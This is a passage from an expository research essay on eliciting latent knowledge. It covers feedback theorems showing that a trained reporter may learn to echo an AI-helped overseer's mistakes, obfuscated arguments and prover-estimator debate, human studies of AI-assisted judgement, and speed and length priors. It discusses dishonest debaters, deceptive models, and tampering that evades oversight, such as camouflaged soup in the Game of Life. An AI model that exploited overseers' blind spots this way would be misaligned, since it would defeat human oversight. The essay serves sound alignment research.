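A third remedy is to look for the few labels that most shift the reporter towards the simulator. Suppose the developers have kept some scenes out of training in which the simulator and the direct translator would disagree. An influence function uses the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each training label shifted the reporter's answers in those scenes, and in which direction. If a handful of labels account for most of the shift towards the simulator, the developers can remove them or recheck them much more carefully.

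Recent work selects labels in other ways. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to estimate, from a model's internal activations, which of a weak teacher's labels are reliable. If people train such a network only on mistakes that the helped overseer can recognise, it may miss the others. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers and data with systematic biases, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This could filter out isolated errors, but a reporter that has learned a systematic mistake may be very confident about it, and the filter would then keep the labels that favour the simulator.

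Even if the remedies removed every error, they would only restore the tie.

### A proof that feedback cannot guarantee honesty

Friedl and colleagues make the same argument mathematically in their theorems about evaluation simulators. The evaluator in their proofs can be a person with AI assistants.

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes represent facts about the world, decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent its rewards. Arrows into a chance or utility node show what the node depends on, and arrows into a decision node show what the agent can see when it chooses. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's choice for everything it might see.

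For the vault, let *Y* be where the diamond really is, *X* what the reporter sees, *R* the reporter's answer and *E* the helped overseer's answer. The reward *U* is 1 if *R* = *E* and 0 otherwise. The developers can't see *Y*, just as they can't see the sunshine in the weather example.

The agent's own diagram of the world may differ from the true one, so Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. An answer *R* is truthful if it equals *Y*, and honest if it is the value of *Y* that the agent's diagram makes most probable, given *X*. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee repeats one of their mistakes, the decision is honest but not truthful. The same is true if the referee overrules a correct report in the mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes.

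#### What correct feedback can achieve

If what an agent sees is enough to determine *Y*, the two properties coincide once the agent is capable enough. Friedl and colleagues measure capability by regret, the reward an agent misses compared with the best possible policy. They rely on a theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent with low regret under many different conditions must have learned a nearly correct model of the world. If its regret is at most *δ*, the probabilities in its model are wrong by at most a constant times *δ*. The true value of *Y* has probability 1 in the correct model, so for a small enough *δ* it has probability above one half in the agent's model. It is then the agent's best guess, so an honest answer is true.

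Developers can therefore reward honesty without reading the agent's beliefs, as long as they can check whether its answers are true. An agent rewarded for being right does best by saying what it thinks is most likely, even if it is sometimes mistaken.

Feedback can also favor the right answer even when the overseer makes random mistakes. Suppose the reporter sees evidence that makes it 99% likely that the diamond is gone, and the overseer mislabels the scene at random 5% of the time (the figures are invented). The probability that the label is "gone" is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941, so "gone" is still the reporter's best answer.

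Now suppose the overseer makes no random errors, but the same evidence points to a trick that the overseer misses 95% of the time. Then "in the room" earns the reward with a probability of at least 0.95, and "gone" earns it with a probability of at most 0.05. The reporter still has strong evidence that the diamond is gone, but the false answer now has the higher expected reward.

#### How the two impossibility proofs work

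The second calculation contains the main idea of the first theorem. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the agent sees, the most probable truth differs from the evaluator's most probable answer. Any agent that earns the highest possible reward must give the evaluator's most probable answer. If the agent is capable enough, it also models the world accurately, so it does not believe that answer and is therefore dishonest.

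The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, such as when a stronger AI chooses the plans. Its proof compares a rule that rewards giving the most probable truth with one that rewards matching the evaluator. Because the evaluator is always right in training, the same policies are best under both rules there.

An agent that always does what is best under the second rule also has a perfect training record under the first. A training method that doesn't distinguish between agents with perfect records may therefore produce it. Under the new conditions, this agent will match the evaluator's mistakes. The 100-plan example is one case of this, with plan 101 as the new condition.

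The proof requires only that such an agent exists, regardless of how it works or how much computation it needs compared with an honest one.

Both theorems concern questions about the value of a single variable, and treat the agent's best guess as its honest answer. Friedl and colleagues' result about accurate models also requires that the agent makes one decision, that the best decision depends on the state of the world, and that the answer affects only the reward. The last condition holds when developers compare the reporter's answers with labels they have already collected, but not in a working vault, where the owner may reject a plan because of what the reporter says.

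#### Whether AI help changes the assumptions

The proofs assume that some variables are hidden from the developers, and AI help is meant to reveal them. An assistant might teach the overseer a new concept, such as memory corruption, or give the overseer evidence about whether memory corruption happened in a particular scene. The overseer needs both. For example, an overseer who fully understands memory corruption may still not know whether a particular plan causes it.

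Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe everything with the same variables, and the impossibility result holds even under that assumption. Teaching the overseer the predictor's concepts brings the vault closer to meeting the assumption, so it does not get around the result.

New evidence matters more. It adds a node to the diagram for the assistant's message, with an arrow to the overseer's answer *E*. If the message lets the overseer identify *Y* correctly under all possible conditions, the two reward rules agree everywhere. Simulating the overseer is then the same as telling the truth, and the theorem about a flawless training record no longer applies. If the message misleads the overseer under even one condition outside training, the theorem still applies. AI help can make such conditions much rarer, which would matter a great deal to the vault's owner even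 if the theorem still applied.

In a debate, or when a critic examines the reporter's answer before the overseer judges it, the answer affects what the overseer hears and so may affect *E*. The theorem about learnable mistakes assumes that the answer does not affect *E*, so it does not strictly cover these kinds of help. The theorem about a flawless training record does not rely on that assumption.

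The other exception is help that lets developers base the reward on the agent's internal state, because Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result covers training strategies that judge an agent only by its behaviour. If an assistant could reliably read what the predictor represents about the diamond, developers could base the reward on that reading, although they would first have to establish that it was correct.

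## Whether AI help can bring the overseer level with the predictor

A reporter that simulates the helped overseer does no harm if the overseer knows everything the predictor knows that could change an answer. Christiano and colleagues worry that teaching people this knowledge may take too many resources. They do not argue that people are incapable of learning it.

### Gradient descent compared with science

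Gradient descent produced the predictor without anyone understanding the adjustments it made. People doing science change their picture of the world only in ways they can follow, and AI assistants would speed this process up without changing its nature. Christiano and colleagues see no reason to expect both processes to acquire the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Which process needs less computation may depend on the fact being learned. Assistants good enough to teach people everything the predictor knows could therefore plausibly take far more computation to train than the predictor did.

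They illustrate this with AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shape a protein folds into. Training a model that can explain, step by step, why a particular protein folds the way it does could easily cost much more than training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold. If that became true of biology generally, the best way to predict living systems would be to train large networks on data, and biologists might know nothing about those networks except that their predictions were good.

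Because the developers must keep their use of computation competitive, this difference leaves the overseer knowing less than the predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor took 100 units of computation to train and the developers can use only 10 more. The predictor has learned forty ways in which hardware faults can corrupt the picture, and the assistants need one unit to work out and explain each one. The overseer learns about ten of them and will mislabel scenes that depend on the other thirty. A reporter that does its best inference in the best human-understandable model obtainable with those 10 units will match every label, and neither the developers nor their assistants will see anything wrong with it.

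If explaining a fact always took as many resources as learning it by gradient descent, the strategy would not work for teaching the overseer everything. That would double the total resources used, and the budget allows only a small increase. But the overseer doesn't need to learn everything, and the assistants can study a predictor that already works instead of starting from nothing. How much this saves is an empirical question that the 2021 argument leaves open.

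Christiano and colleagues accept that a proposer could defeat their counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn, but they don't see how anyone would show this. A critic can answer "no" each time the proposer asks whether people could discover some feature of the world by a given method, and it is hard to catch such a critic in a contradiction. The proposer would also have to show that people could learn these things soon enough, because knowledge that took thousands of years of assisted research would come too late to label anything.

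"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers having people replace their own model of the world with whichever one gradient descent finds to be the best predictor. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", in which case people could use it to label only the footage itself.

### Universality

Christiano had earlier tried to define when an overseer is well enough informed. *Towards formalizing universality* calls a question-answering system universal if, roughly, it is better informed than any simpler computation. The system could be a person with assistants, a debate or a large organised team, and the computation could be the predictor.

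Comparing the overseer with the predictor requires a way to establish what each believes. One can ask the overseer directly. Christiano allows any reasonable method of attributing beliefs to an arbitrary computation based on its behaviour. If a chess program makes a move, an observer can assume that it is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position. If a program outputs 1 when given the number 113327, and would have output 0 if that number were composite, an observer can conclude that the program "knows" the number is prime. The overseer's beliefs must be at least as good as those that any of these methods would attribute to the computation.

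Let E₁ stand for the overseer's estimates, E₂ for the predictor's, and E for the estimates of an onlooker who is deciding which of them to trust. The overseer dominates the predictor, from the onlooker's point of view, if for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple piece of information Φ about the two sets of estimates,

E[*X* | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[*X*] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

An overseer is universal if the onlooker goes on trusting it even after learning what the predictor thinks. In the four-variable net, the overseer gave a probability of about 0.1% that the diamond was gone, and the predictor gave 99%. An onlooker who knew both figures and how good the predictor's forecasts were would side with the predictor, so that overseer is not universal. A universal overseer would already have allowed for whatever led the predictor to 99%, so the onlooker would stay with the overseer's figure.

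No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, since a more sophisticated one always exists. The help must therefore grow with the predictor, and Christiano hopes that a helped overseer will need only a constant multiple of the resources used by the computation under review. The size of that constant matters for a competitive solution to eliciting latent knowledge. Needing a tenth more resources than the predictor would probably be acceptable, while needing ten times as many would not.

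The definition is demanding because people have good reason to trust some computations they do not understand. Suppose a program searches through many simple classifiers, keeps one that labels a set of training images well, and applies it to a new image. The classifier's success on the training images is a reason to believe its label for the new one. A universal overseer must be able to work out everything the classifier's rules imply about the new image, and cannot dismiss the classifier as opaque. A predictor trained by gradient descent is this kind of computation.

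*Towards formalizing universality* examines several styles of reasoning to see where an overseer might fail. If the classifier makes short deductions from a few axioms, a large team with AI help can follow the deductions, see that the axioms explain the data and come to believe the axioms. If the classifier simulates a room atom by atom, the team must also find the link between the atoms and the people in the room. Christiano hopes this link is not much harder to find than the simulation was, since a simulation that explains familiar events must already encode part of the link.

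The hardest example is a forecasting method that fills in a large table of numbers by solving an optimisation problem, then takes its forecast from one corner. The other entries may represent accurate beliefs about the world. There may be an argument for why the method works, but it could be much harder to find than the method itself, and a version that people could follow might be much longer than the method. Other successful methods may have no such argument. The overseer would have to conclude from the method's record that it is reliable, and then work out what each entry refers to.

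Christiano was tentatively optimistic about overseeing an AI that designs other AIs by reasoning, because an overseer who understands the AI's reasons can also understand the design they led to. He was much more worried about opaque computations that "just work", and he thought no available practical form of debate or amplification was plausibly universal without some further idea. The strategy needs universality, but nobody has shown that any form of AI help provides it.

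### Obfuscated arguments

Debate may also leave a gap between the overseer and the predictor, because an assistant may know an answer but have no way to show a person that it is right.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, and repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

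The earlier example of counting primes relied on the opponent being able to tell which half of the range had the wrong count. In a debate about factors, the opponent may be unable to locate the error. A quick test can show that a very large number is composite without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and asserts that no interval contains a factor. The opponent knows from the test that at least one of these assertions is false, but identifying a false one would require progress on factoring the number, which may be computationally infeasible for both sides.

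Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has a million steps and one flaw, a judge who examines a thousand steps has one chance in a thousand of finding it. Honest arguments can also look the same to the judge as obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano began to write out two honest arguments and already had around 30 statements with less than half of each tree expanded. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single statement. The dishonest debater can claim that such an argument contains a mistake they can't locate, just as the honest debater does about an obfuscated argument.

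AI help may not bring the overseer level with the predictor, because some knowledge comes from generalising from many examples rather than from reasoning in steps. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence, even if the expert can't write down an argument for it that a layperson could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about the length of arguments. An argument may be short in a form that an AI can judge, but need so many steps in a form that a human can judge that the AI could never write it out.

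In the vault example, an assistant might learn from many recordings that certain instruction sequences corrupt the memory, and correctly report this. But the overseer cannot distinguish this claim from an equally confident false one backed by a long argument, so it has to accept both or reject both. Accepting both lets errors into the labels, while rejecting both keeps the labels cleaner but leaves memory corruption out of the overseer's model.

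Assuming that the assistants are honest hides this difficulty, because an overseer who was sure of their honesty could take their word. Debate was supposed to be one way to provide that assurance. If it can do so only for claims with checkable arguments, AI help can extend the overseer's knowledge only to those claims.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that nobody has to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only says how probable each sub-claim is. The prover then picks a sub-claim to pursue and says whether its estimated probability is too high, too low or about right. Only if the prover names the direction of the error correctly does it earn a reward, which is proportional to the size of the error. Rewards grow from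 round to round, and in the last round a human judgement replaces the estimate.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. The prover most likely picks a true part, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats this on the part it picked, the error falls to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument, because it can't exploit the estimator's uncertainty about the flaw without knowing where the flaw is.

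Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this game, an honest prover with a suitable argument can secure a minimum reward against any estimator, however powerful. They also prove that for every prover there is an estimator, needing not too much more computation, that limits the prover's average reward to an amount proportional to how often the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. Developers could therefore use the average reward to check whether training had worked.

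For an argument to be suitable, the prover must be able to answer every sub-claim that comes up, and the argument must be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if changing each sub-claim with probability at most *ε* changes the conclusion with probability at most *ρε*. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, reversing the majority requires overturning a quarter of those favourable studies, so *ρ* is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, overturning any one of those 50 reverses the majority, so *ρ* is 50. A chain of a thousand steps that must all be right has a *ρ* of 1,000.

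The requirements can be severe. The theorem guarantees that the prover is right more than 95% of the time at equilibrium if each condition fails on at most a share 0.01/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of questions, where *d* is the depth of the debate. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 10, this is about 2 questions in a billion. The estimator's computation also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each step. For ten sub-claims that factor is about a billion, which is a drawback for an approach that works best when many separate pieces of evidence support a claim.

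A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), removes some of these drawbacks. The second debater either wins by showing that the first has made an argument too sensitive to small errors, or draws one of the argument's sub-claims at random to examine further. In the drug example, if the majority claim is false, the first debater has misdescribed at least a quarter of the studies listed as favourable, so one random draw has at least a 1 in 4 chance of hitting a false sub-claim. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims over three levels, exhaustive checking would cover 970,299 of them, while catching the lie takes roughly 4³ = 64 debates, times a modest factor for extra certainty. Under this protocol, honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question separately instead of on average.

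Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, a source of answers about which it assumes nothing else. To go further, a theory of debate would need to use something about how people reach their judgements.

These results do more to protect the overseer from false arguments than to supply missing knowledge. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the prover loses when no stable argument exists, even if the claim is true, because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. An overseer could thus learn about memory corruption if dozens of independent tests pointed to it. But the protocol would reject the claim if the only case for it were a long trace of hardware operations, every one of which had to be right. It would therefore also reject anything the predictor had learned purely from examples.

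### What the grandmasters learned

Chess offers a rare chance to measure how much of a machine's knowledge experts can learn. Schut and colleagues taught four grandmasters to play more like AlphaZero. The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no explanation in words. A solution was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

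| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's moves, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general.

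Even if teaching produced all of the gain, the players still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves afterwards. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the same square. The advance weakens the black king enough that a later queen sacrifice gives White an advantage instead of losing the game. Every strong player knows the general idea of provoking a weakness, but it is much harder to know that it matters in this position. The researchers could not say exactly what united the positions that shared a concept.

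The 13 concepts were also a selected group. The researchers discarded 97.6% of their candidates when they tested whether another AI could learn them, and 27.1% of the remainder for lack of novelty. Many candidates were already known or applied to only one position, so the 97.6% is not a measure of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that another AI had been able to learn, so the result cannot be extended to those that failed the test.

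The AI test bears on the comparison between gradient descent and science because passing on a concept took much less training than discovering it. The student, an earlier version of AlphaZero, made 50 passes through a small set of examples and reached a level on the concept that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach. This supports the hope that assistants could use a trained predictor as a teacher. But the student, unlike a person, shared its teacher's architecture and much of its training, and this may be why the grandmasters gained much less.

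Some evidence suggests that the best play relies on representations further from human ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. The deeper layers might hold ideas that people lack, or they might have discarded familiar concepts after using them, so the drop alone does not establish a gap in concepts that would change an overseer's answers.

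### How much help improves human judgement

Most experiments on AI-assisted judgement use questions whose answers some people already know. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) does this deliberately, in a design called sandwiching. The model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts, whose knowledge is used only to mark the result. Ten participants, five for each of two tasks, answered 100 questions by chatting with an unreliable assistant. One task used specialist exam questions. The other gave participants five minutes to answer a question about a story of some 5,000 words, too little time to read it properly. With the assistant's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had on their own.

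People in that study could question the assistant, compare its replies and use their own judgement, so the pair did better than either did alone. In later studies, the AI had a reason to mislead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which a single AI adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with this adviser than when two AIs argued against each other, and the adviser caused many of the human judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

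Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 human participants, in which debate helped and a single adviser did not. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one, so debate had to correct the mistaken judges without making the others doubt their true belief.

The most relevant test for a strategy that relies on teaching had participants read a debate about one aspect of a technology and then answer a question about another. If the debate had improved their understanding of the technology, it should have helped them with that question too. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a change of that size could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 1.0). The debates were short, with three turns of at most 100 words for each side, and longer study might help more. Still, the clear gain was on the question under debate. An overseer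 who improves only on the questions debated would need help again with every scene, and would learn little that would help them spot the next unfamiliar trick.

Combining judges helped more. Weighted voting by groups of people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. People's high-confidence judgements after a debate were also more reliable, which fits the idea of leaving doubtful scenes out of the training data. But when panels of similar judges deliberated together, outnumbered members who were right gave up their answers more often than outnumbered members who were wrong corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. A team of overseers taught by the same assistants would probably resemble a panel of similar judges.

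AI judges, which developers might prefer because they are cheap, gained less consistently. In one comparison by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop was not statistically significant. The debaters were a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5. The models in these experiments are well behind the best of late 2026, so a current assistant might explain a topic better, but it might equally make a stronger case for the wrong side.

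All of these studies need an answer key, so they can show whether help brings a layperson closer to what experts know. They have found that it often does, though never all the way. They cannot test facts that a predictor has learned but no person knows, and the safety of a simulator of the helped overseer depends on those facts. The chess study comes closer to testing them because it used AlphaZero's own moves as the answer key.

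### Explicit results and latent knowledge

AI systems now do some of the work that Christiano and colleagues called "doing science". Li and colleagues mention novel mathematical research among the tasks developers train them to do. This work is relevant to the 2021 guess about the relative resources required, but it matters whether a result is explicit, meaning the AI states it with reasons or data that people can check, or latent in a network that only predicts well.

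Suppose a general-purpose model designed a new protein and explained its reasoning. A laboratory test showing that the protein bound to its target would confirm the model's prediction, but not the reason it gave. If the model had used a specialised network like AlphaFold to choose among candidate proteins, part of the useful knowledge would also have stayed in a network that predicts without explaining. An overseer would face the same problem with an assistant that can devise ways to corrupt the camera's memory but still consults an opaque model to find out which will work.

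People have a better chance of catching up in mathematics, because a system that proves a theorem has to write down every step explicitly, and software can check the result. Li and colleagues count such automatic checks among the main drivers of recent progress in AI. A proof is highly unstable in the sense used for debate, since one wrong step can ruin it, but a computer can check every step with little compute instead of sampling them. No such checker exists for the claim that a diamond is still on its pedestal. Understanding a finished proof also doesn't reveal what the model that found it had learned about which approaches were worth trying, and a predictor's knowledge of cameras may be more like that unwritten knowledge than like the proof.

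Outside mathematics, scientists also have to test their ideas, and an untested hypothesis about transistors is of little use to an overseer who has to label a scene with confidence. If assistants propose mechanisms faster than anyone can test them, human knowledge will grow only as fast as the tests, so laboratory time will be a limit as well as the computation that Christiano and colleagues counted. Meanwhile, gradient descent can keep extracting patterns from existing recordings. But an assistant checking whether memory corruption explains a predictor's forecast can run many variations of the scene through the predictor in the time it takes to set up one experiment, although the outputs will show only what the camera would see.

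## When simulating a helped overseer stays cheap

If two reporters make equally few errors on the training labels, the outcome depends on what else the training process favours. Many training methods favour networks with short descriptions, for instance by shrinking any parameter that the data do not require. Developers can also add a penalty for computation. Training then minimises

errors on the labels + *λ* × penalty,

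where *λ* sets how heavily the penalty counts. With perfect labels, the direct translator and the simulator of the helped overseer both make zero errors, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. AI assistants matter here because they give the simulator more to reproduce: the person's reasoning, and also whatever the assistants contributed.

### Description length

A reporter that simulates an unaided overseer needs a description of how that person models the world and reasons, and of how to extract the video from the predictor's state. A translator needs only a description of how each human concept appears in the predictor. This description looks shorter because it leaves out how the concepts relate to one another. A translator that answered only one kind of question, such as where the diamonds are, could be shorter still.

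But the simulator's description has a fixed length, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid bodies, the translator must say which bodies are people. If it represents molecules, the translator must also say how molecules make up bodies, and atoms or fields would add further layers. They do not think this example is realistic, and the physical world has only finite complexity, but they worry that messier mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect.

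Let *h* be the length of the description of the unaided human, *a* the length that the added help requires, and *t*(*P*) the length of a translator for a predictor of size *P*, all measured in parameters. The simulator of the helped overseer is shorter when

*h* + *a* < *t*(*P*).

Suppose *h* is 10⁹, *a* is 10¹⁰ and *t*(*P*) is *P*/1000. These invented numbers illustrate how help can delay the point at which the simulator becomes the shorter reporter.

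| Predictor size *P* | Translator length *t*(*P*) | Shorter reporter without help (*h* = 10⁹) | Shorter reporter with help (*h* + *a* = 1.1 × 10¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁸ | Translator | Translator |
| 5 × 10¹² | 5 × 10⁹ | Simulator | Translator |
| 10¹⁴ | 10¹¹ | Simulator | Simulator |

Without help, the simulator becomes shorter than the translator once the predictor exceeds 10¹² parameters. With help, this happens at 1.1 × 10¹³ parameters. In this example, AI help keeps the translator shorter for predictors up to 11 times larger.

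Even that may be too generous, because *a* counts only the help a reporter needs to match the labels. The assistants might teach the overseer a whole course in semiconductor physics, but if only a single fact about memory corruption affects any label, a simulator could leave out the rest. If the useful part took 10⁸ parameters instead of 10¹⁰, help would raise the crossover by only a tenth. To meet the Alignment Research Center's demand that the simulator's complexity should matter for predicting the training data, developers would therefore need questions that draw on as much as possible of what the assistants taught.

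### Help that grows with the predictor

A fixed amount of help eventually stops being enough if the translator keeps growing. But developers who train a larger predictor can usually build better assistants too, so *a* may also grow.

If *a* is a fixed share of *P*, the size of that share determines whether the simulator can become shorter than the translator. If *a* is at least *P*/1000, the help alone is at least as long as the translator, so the simulator never becomes shorter. If *a* is *P*/2000, the simulator becomes shorter once *P* passes 2 × 10¹².

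Help might instead grow with the square root of the predictor's size. If *a* is 10⁴ × √*P*, it equals 10¹⁰ for a predictor of 10¹² parameters. When the predictor has 10¹⁴ parameters, the simulator and translator are almost the same size, at 1.01 × 10¹¹ and 10¹¹ parameters. At 10¹⁶, the simulator needs about 10¹² and the translator 10¹³. The simulator eventually becomes smaller than the translator if help grows more slowly than translation, and larger if help grows faster.

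The quantity *a* measures length rather than computation, so it can be a thousandth even though a competitive budget might allow the assistants a few per cent of the predictor's computation. Years of work by assistants can produce a result that fits on one page, and the simulator has to store only the page.

The work of translation might also grow more slowly than the example assumes. If larger predictors keep using concepts close to human ones, *t*(*P*) could level off, and modest help would be enough for a predictor of any size. Christiano and colleagues consider this possible, but they also think networks might become harder to understand as they pass human ability. They don't estimate either growth rate.

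### Running time

A penalty on computation seems more likely to favor the translator. A simulator has to run an inference through the human's whole model of the world to answer even one question, while a translator might only need to look up a few of the predictor's variables. But in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, almost any answer could depend on a great many of them, and reading those would take time.

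The translator has another advantage, which can grow with the predictor. The predictor has already worked out what is happening in the scene, and the translator can use the result, while the simulator has to start again from the footage. If the inferences are too hard to do perfectly, extra computation produces more correct answers, and the predictor has already done much of it for the translator. But if a reporter can do every inference in the training scenes exactly, the simulator's running time stops growing, and a large enough predictor makes translation the slower method.

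How much AI help slows the simulator depends on when the overseer receives it. Knowledge taught in advance makes the simulator longer, but the simulator can store it once and look it up for each question. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, an essay on favouring fast models, similarly argues that a deceptive model, which only pretends to share its developers' goal, needs time to work out what they want to see but can save the conclusion and reuse it. When the overseer gets new help with each question, such as a debate about every scene, the simulator has to rerun the debate or find a faster way to guess the verdict.

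Suppose, for illustration, that translation takes 10¹¹ operations per question and simulating an unaided person takes 10⁹. Looking up stored lessons might take another 10⁹, so a simulator of a well-taught overseer would be 50 times as fast as the translator. If the overseer were instead helped by a debate of ten turns, at 10¹² operations each, the simulator would be about 100 times as slow as the translator.

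Training could still select a simulator that only approximates the verdict. A rule of thumb might predict the verdict with 9 × 10¹⁰ fewer operations per question than the translator, using only 10¹⁰, and be wrong once in a thousand questions. Training would favour it over the translator only if the penalty on computation were heavy enough for this saving to outweigh the errors.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* describes an extreme version of the same problem, in which the penalty on computation is so strong that the best reporter is a table of memorised training answers, fast but useless for anything new. A milder penalty can still reward bad shortcuts. For example, a model of balls bouncing in a box can save time by checking for collisions only between neighbours. If the balls rarely left their own region during training, this model will fail when they mix.

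The usual remedy is to favour short descriptions as well as speed, but that brings back the earlier difficulty. The translator may be so much longer than the simulator that its greater speed does not make up for its extra length. According to the essay, this is where the argument that a speed penalty would favour the translator breaks down. The essay also expresses more general doubt that such penalties lead to sensible models, though it does not dismiss them.

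Developers also have to choose what the penalty measures. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* points out that the comparison depends on this choice, and that the simulator could win without very careful adjustment. If the penalty measures the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, a thousand assistants searching in parallel add no more to it than one does, but every extra turn of a debate increases it. If it counts every operation, a thousand assistants add a thousand times as much as one. A third option is to count the logic gates in a circuit that computes the answer, which combines length and work in a single number and leaves no balance to tune. *Musings on the Speed Prior* finds no clear reason why that particular balance should or shouldn't favour the translator.

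### The Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues check their argument about size in the Game of Life, a world simple enough to write down as a program. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and its complete physics is the set of rules for updating them. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

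The people in the example see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, not the individual cells. From these counts they have worked out a list of objects. One kind always has a count of 4 and stays still. A second has a count of 5 and moves diagonally. A third has a count of 13 and moves along a row or column. They call confusing regions "active", and they know from experience that an active region produces an object of the second kind on 2% of steps and one of the third kind on 0.1%.

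The predictor considers complete histories of the grid's cells that obey the rules, discards those that conflict with the counts seen so far, and forecasts later counts from the rest. Someone might ask for the probability that a certain object is at a certain place and time. The translator stores the pattern of cells that makes up each object, and adds up the probability of every history in which that object's pattern appears at that place and time. The simulator converts the histories back into counts and predicts what a person would infer from them.

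As objects get bigger, pictures of them take more bits. A picture of a pattern that fills a million cells may take a million bits, one per cell, and a pattern twice as large may take twice as many. The person's rule for the same object needs a count, a direction, a speed and a frequency. Writing down a count of one million takes about 20 bits, and doubling the count adds one more. With large enough objects, the translator is therefore longer than the simulator, even though the physics can be stated in a sentence. The translator may also be slower, because it has to compare every cell with its picture, while the people's observations become coarser as their objects grow.

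This depends on large objects having no short description in terms of cells. A description of an enormous pattern built by repeating a small one would need little more than the small pattern and an instruction to repeat it. The example proves that translation can be more complex than simulation in a fully specified world, but not that it is in worlds like ours.

The simplicity of the physics also makes one possible remedy ineffective. A translator describes how the predictor represents each concept, so developers might use it to shorten their description of the predictor, which would offset part of the translator's length. But when the predictor consists of three rules applied over and over, there is almost nothing left to shorten.

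*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier and admittedly incomplete version, includes a form of tampering. In its example, people sort what they see into still life (which never changes), "soup" (which churns unpredictably) and gliders. They protect an important glider with thick walls of still life. An adversary turns part of a wall into soup that regulates its own count, so it looks exactly like still life from outside. The translator reports soup, while the simulator reports that the wall is intact.

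Neither version includes AI assistants, but an assistant could teach the overseer that soup can hold its count steady. Simulating an overseer who knows this takes almost no extra computation, because it adds only one rule to the list. The overseer would then be suspicious of every wall without knowing which walls are soup. Each square in this version measures 10⁷ by 10⁷ cells, so to find out whether a wall is soup, an assistant might have to work out what is happening among 10¹⁴ cells. A simulator that had to reproduce such findings for one wall after another would need a lot of computation.

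The same world illustrates a difficulty with growing a translator in small steps. Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed training a series of slightly larger predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalising only the change from one reporter to the next. In the example with *t*(*P*) = *P*/1000, a translator for a predictor of 5 × 10¹¹ parameters is shorter than either simulator. Enlarging the predictor by 1% adds 5 × 10⁶ parameters to the translator, while switching to the simulator of the helped overseer would take 1.1 × 10¹⁰ parameters. Helping the overseer would make the switch even less attractive.

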